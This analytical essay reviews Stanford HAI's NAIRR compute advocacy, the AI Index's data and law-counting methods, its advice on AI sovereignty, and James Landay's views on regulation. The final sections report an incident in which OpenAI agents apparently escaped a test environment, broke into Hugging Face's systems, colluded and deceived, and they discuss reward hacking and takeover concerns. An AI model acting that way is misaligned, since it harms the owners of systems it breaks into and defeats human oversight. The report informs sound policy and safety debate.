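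So far, though, the pilot has relied heavily on publicly funded machines, and companies have mostly donated their services. Nvidia pledged support worth $30 million and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. These gifts help the donors, because researchers who learn on one company's system may later pay to stay on it. The gifts are also unreliable. In January 2026, the applicants' guide listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause". More public machines would reduce this dependence but would cost more than accepting donations.

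A second problem is that the NAIRR is currently too small for academics to build systems that rival those of the leading companies. HAI weakens its case when it suggests that public investment will close that gap. The programme is easier to defend as a way to support smaller projects, such as testing existing models for security flaws, training a model to detect disease in medical scans, or teaching a class. Even for this work, demand seems to exceed supply. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that contributes privacy software to the pilot, mentions requests for 100 million chip-hours. The 1,360 newest chips would have to run non-stop for more than eight years to provide that.

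Open science carries a different risk, because once a laboratory publishes a model, anyone can copy it, remove its safeguards and use it to cause harm, and the laboratory can't take it back. Landay answers that you can't judge whether systems are safe "if you don't know what's in them". That is a good reason to let independent researchers inspect a model, but they can do that without everyone being able to download it.

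Academics could also reply, often correctly today, that their models are too weak to add much danger. That becomes less true as universities get the computing HAI wants for them. The October 2025 essay makes no exception for dangerous work. The Senate bill is more flexible. It would have NSF encourage open-source software without requiring it, so NSF could ask for a safety review before a team releases a powerful model.

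Universities are asking for money for themselves. Li helped plan a programme that her own university can use. Two other members of the task force came from the University of California San Diego and the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which now run the operations center.

The best reply is that the NAIRR helps poorer universities most. Stanford has its own supercomputer and a small college may have nothing comparable, but both can apply to the NAIRR on the same terms. That defence doesn't extend to team science, because few universities could assemble 30 specialists around one project. Landay himself says that "no other university" matches Stanford's range of expertise. If Congress paid for large teams without also expanding the NAIRR, much of the money would probably go to places like Stanford.

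## Giving governments data and advice

HAI asks governments for research money and also gives them information, mainly through the AI Index and its papers on AI sovereignty. Landay co-wrote the sovereignty papers and had a smaller part in the Index. He also often talks to journalists about regulation and risk.

### Who produces the AI Index

The AI Index began as part of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term Stanford project on AI and society. HAI now produces it, and the team has tracked AI since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), came out in April 2026 and is more than 400 pages long.

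Sha Sajadieh leads the project and edits the report. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a research institute, chair its 18-member steering committee. HAI also credits committee members, chapter by chapter, for data, analysis, advice or commentary. Landay joined the committee for the 2026 edition, as Etchemendy left, according to Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, a set of notes on the reports. HAI credits Landay on the chapters about research and education. Wald worked on those about policy and public opinion.

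HAI calls the Index independent, but five of the 18 committee members hold posts at companies: Anthropic, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Salesforce and AI21 Labs. The Salesforce and AI21 members, who also work at Stanford, contributed to the chapter on how well AI models perform. According to Business Data Solutions, Google and OpenAI help fund the Index, along with the National Science Foundation, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the companies Quid and Infosys. HAI publishes the raw data behind its charts, so outsiders can check for favouritism.

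The Index also depends on companies for some of its data. Most of its figures on business use of AI, including the figure that 88% of organisations now use the technology, come from a survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on adopting AI. HAI warns in the Index's introduction that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data about it.

### How HAI counts AI laws

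Officials and journalists often want to know how many AI laws a country has passed. For the 2026 edition, HAI worked with Digital Policy Alert, a group that tracks technology rules, to count them in the G20, a group of large economies:

1. An AI agent visits a set list of legislative websites. It searches for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm" in the local language and collects the links.
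2. Google's Gemini model reads each document, decides whether it is AI legislation and discards those that seem irrelevant.
3. A second AI reading records the bill's number, subject and status, which allows the team to remove duplicates and leave out bills that haven't passed.
4. A third reading copies out the passages that support these decisions.
5. The AI Index team checks every law that remains.

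The last step catches laws that don't belong in the count, but it can't catch a law that the agent missed or Gemini discarded.

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) chapter ranks the United States first, with 25 AI laws between 2016 and 2025. South Korea has 17, France and Japan have ten each, and China and Argentina have one each. The chapter's timeline also includes Chinese rules from March 2025 that require labels on AI-generated content, but the ranking doesn't count them as a law, presumably because regulators issued them. The ranking lists only countries, so it leaves out the European Union's AI Act.

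HAI also acknowledges that a huge bill with several AI provisions counts only once, and that one major law may matter more than dozens of narrow ones. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) republishes the figures with similar warnings.

HAI also changed its method for counting AI laws. For the 2025 edition, it searched laws in 116 countries and territories for the phrase "artificial intelligence", according to Our World in Data's *National strategies on artificial intelligence*. The new count covers only the G20, so most governments can no longer look themselves up. Readers comparing the two editions could also mistake the change of method for a change in the number of laws, as HAI warns in a footnote.

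The measured growth in American state AI laws depends heavily on how they are counted. HAI counted 131 new laws in 2024, according to the *Policy and Governance* chapter of the previous edition, and 150 in 2025, a rise of about 15%. MultiState.ai, which tracks state bills, counted 99 and then 144 in *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a rise of 45%. A legislator could therefore cite a respectable source to say that state lawmaking is growing steadily or that it is growing very fast.

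HAI also describes its method for counting state laws in two different ways. According to a footnote in the policy chapter, the count includes only laws containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", but according to the appendix, the team added laws from MultiState's list that don't contain it.

A bigger problem is that the totals don't show whether rules are getting stricter. HAI counted 58 federal AI regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016. That count includes President Trump's order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which told agencies to suspend or cancel actions taken under President Biden's AI order. Likewise, HAI's examples of state AI laws include a Montana act that limits the government's power to restrict computing.

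Many state AI proposals don't regulate companies. A fifth of the state AI bills in 2025 dealt with how public agencies buy, use and oversee AI, according to *More than 1000 AI bills later*, an analysis by the Washington think tank AEI. A policymaker who wants to know how tightly a state regulates AI developers would therefore have to read its laws instead of counting its bills.

### Findings and use

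In the 2026 policy chapter, HAI counted 102 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2025, up from five in 2017. Industry's share rose from 13% in the 2017–18 Congress to 37% in the current one, while academia's fell from 26% to 15%. Academics still testify more often than they used to, since 15% of 102 is about 15 people. But industry's larger share strengthens HAI's case for teaching congressional staff in ways other than testimony.

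HAI also found that federal agencies committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone.

HAI reported that 73% of experts expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. In the United States, 31% of people trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Across the surveyed countries, people trusted the European Union more than the United States or China to regulate AI effectively. Worldwide, optimism and nervousness about AI both rose in 2025.

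Annual reports on AI date quickly, and HAI published an update in November 2026, Sajadieh's *The Jagged Edge of the AI Boom*. According to HAI, AI investment had passed $1 trillion by then, and the new data showed a more uneven picture of public feeling and the job market than before.

HAI's evidence that governments use the Index is mainly citations. Senior policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have referred to it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page. Sajadieh also presented the 2026 edition at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where Perrault discussed the economic data with researchers from LinkedIn and Brookings. Elham Tabassi, who opened the event, directs Brookings' AI work and sits on the Index's steering committee, according to the Brookings (2026) transcript and HAI's committee list.

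This is good evidence that the Index reaches people who work on policy, but weaker evidence that it influences their decisions, because an official can cite a statistic to support a decision already made. HAI could make a stronger case by naming a budget or a bill that changed because of its data.

### Advice on AI sovereignty

The 2026 Index also covers AI sovereignty, the subject of Landay's two policy papers. In December 2025 he predicted that sovereignty would "gain huge steam" in 2026 as countries tried to show their independence from AI companies and the American political system. As examples, he said in Lynch's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (2025) that a country might build its own large language model, or run someone else's on its own chips so that its data never leaves the country.

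These are very different projects. In *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma*, published in February 2026, Landay and three members of HAI's policy staff, Juan Pava, Caroline Meinhardt and Elena Cryst, argued that confusion over the term was holding back policy. The paper is one of the sources for the Index's section on sovereignty. There, HAI defines sovereignty as a state's capacity to "act deliberately and make independent decisions" about AI, and divides it into infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent.

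After the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Landay explained how a government might use these divisions. In Stanford HAI's *What Davos Said About AI This Year* (2026), he advised countries to define their goals, such as national security, prosperity or protecting their culture, before choosing which parts of AI to control.

A country that wants to keep its patients' medical records within its borders could run a foreign model in a domestic data centre and accept that it depends on others for the model and the chips. A country worried about a language that commercial chatbots handle badly would have more reason to train a model, and could rent the computers abroad.

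In July 2026 Meinhardt, Pava, Caroline Yee and Landay published *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of what companies sell to governments as "AI sovereignty". They advised policymakers to focus on "calibrating interdependence" instead of seeking full self-sufficiency, according to Stanford HAI. In other words, a government should decide which kinds of dependence it can accept and reduce the others.

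The Index gives examples of this market. OpenAI has extended Stargate, its data centre programme, through partnerships with countries including the United Arab Emirates, Norway, India and Argentina. Nvidia builds what it calls AI factories, usually with a local telecoms company. A government that signs such a deal gets computing power within its borders but still relies on an American company for the technology.

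The case against full self-sufficiency is strong. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so even the United States can't supply itself. Most countries are much further behind. HAI counted 1,618 models from the United States up to 2025, 849 from China and two from Latin America and the Caribbean. It found 44 publicly backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia but only two in South Asia. These counts miss some work, including small African language models, but large gaps would remain even with better records.

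The advice is harder to apply when the partner is unreliable. A small country that buys American chips depends on the United States far more than the reverse. Landay said that President Trump's comments about Greenland had "cast a bit of a shadow" over Davos and led people to ask what happens if partners can't be trusted. A government with that fear may reasonably pay for a weaker system that no foreign power can switch off.

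HAI isn't neutral here either, because American AI companies help fund it and would lose business if other countries built everything themselves. The Trump administration is also promoting exports of complete packages of American AI. But Landay's preferred alternative wouldn't suit HAI's corporate funders. He wants countries to build open-source models together, so that no single company or country controls them.

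As a first step, HAI has signed an agreement to work on open models with ETH Zürich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technology institutes. In January 2026 Landay said HAI was also talking to other governments and research centres. Shared models would let a country keep using a system after a falling-out with its partners, though it would still need a supply of chips.

### Landay on regulation and risk

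Landay supports regulation but has mostly worried about harms that AI already causes. An undated interview on HAI's site is headlined *Real AI Threats Are Disinformation, Bias, And Lack Of Transparency*. In 2024 he thought catastrophic scenarios would require major breakthroughs.

That July, the San Francisco Examiner interviewed Landay about SB 1047, a California bill on testing AI models for safety before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety procedures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 is close to what Landay has asked for in general, because it relies mainly on disclosure.

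In 2024 Landay discussed the expected repeal of federal AI rules, and in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required developers of advanced models to report to the government, so revoking it removed one source of the transparency Landay wanted.

His biggest prediction for 2026 was that there would be no artificial general intelligence. He also thought that investment in data centres looked like "a very speculative bubble", that many AI projects would fail, and that progress was "asymptoting", or levelling off, as developers ran out of good data.

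Landay was right that sovereignty would become a major subject. Whether he was right about general intelligence depends on the definition, and it is too early to judge his prediction about a bubble, which can grow for years before it bursts. He was wrong that progress would level off. Four months later, the AI Index committee he had just joined put the opposite finding at the top of its report: "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating".

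At Davos in January, Landay said that making AI good for society takes human-centered design, ethics training for the people who build it, and regulation. Although he is sceptical about AI catastrophe, he supports regulation because "some actors will cut corners or cheat".

By September 2026, public debate about AI had become much more anxious. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) described a split between most people, who found AI only modestly useful, and many of its builders and heaviest users, who feared it could severely damage or destroy humanity. On 16 September, the San Francisco Examiner published an interview with Landay under the headline "Stanford AI Expert Calls For More Transparency, Less Doomerism".

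There is a good argument for Landay's emphasis on transparency. HAI found that the most capable models are also the least transparent, because developers increasingly withhold their training code, the size of their datasets and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Present harms are also growing. HAI reported 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Legislators can act on both problems without first settling whether AI might one day escape human control.

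### The case for greater alarm

Six days after Landay's interview, HAI published *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, an account of a panel at which three of his colleagues took the danger more seriously than he had. Wald, who chaired it, began with a recent incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents appeared to communicate and collude, and some seemed to sacrifice themselves for the task. They also appeared to know that people might detect them, and took steps to deceive.

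Diyi Yang, a computer scientist who had co-written a report on human-centered language models with Landay that summer, told the panel that researchers already knew about reward hacking. A model does this when it finds a shortcut that satisfies its objective without doing what people wanted. The scale was new to her, with hundreds of agents working together over a long period, and researchers understood little about what drove them. Surya Ganguli, an applied physicist, said that groups of models can behave in ways that no single model does, and that the science of such groups is only beginning.

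Rob Reich, a political scientist and HAI associate director, was most troubled by what looked like deliberate deception. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published forensic reports on the incident. Reich considered their findings alongside the lack of a mature science of how leading models behave and concluded, "I think we have genuine cause for concern."

Some prominent researchers outside Stanford go further. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback who founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. One worry is that training rewards a model for scoring well instead of helping people, so it learns to get high scores without doing what people want. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, has warned that AI may become more intelligent than people and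 that nobody knows how to control such a system.

The Hugging Face incident is evidence against Landay's 2024 view. Existing systems deceived, coordinated and broke into other people's computers, all of which are important steps in many catastrophic scenarios. The need for "major breakthroughs" no longer seems a safe reason for policymakers to put off the question of catastrophic risk. But the incident doesn't show that Christiano and Hinton are right, since a break-in at one company is far less than a takeover.

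Like Landay, the panellists wanted more transparency. They also wanted independent testing, public oversight and much more research into how AI behaves. They had good reason to ask for more than disclosure, because OpenAI could publish everything it knows about a model's training data and still be unable to predict what several hundred copies will do together. Someone has to test the agents in groups, and given Reich's concern about deception, the testers can't simply trust the agents' answers.
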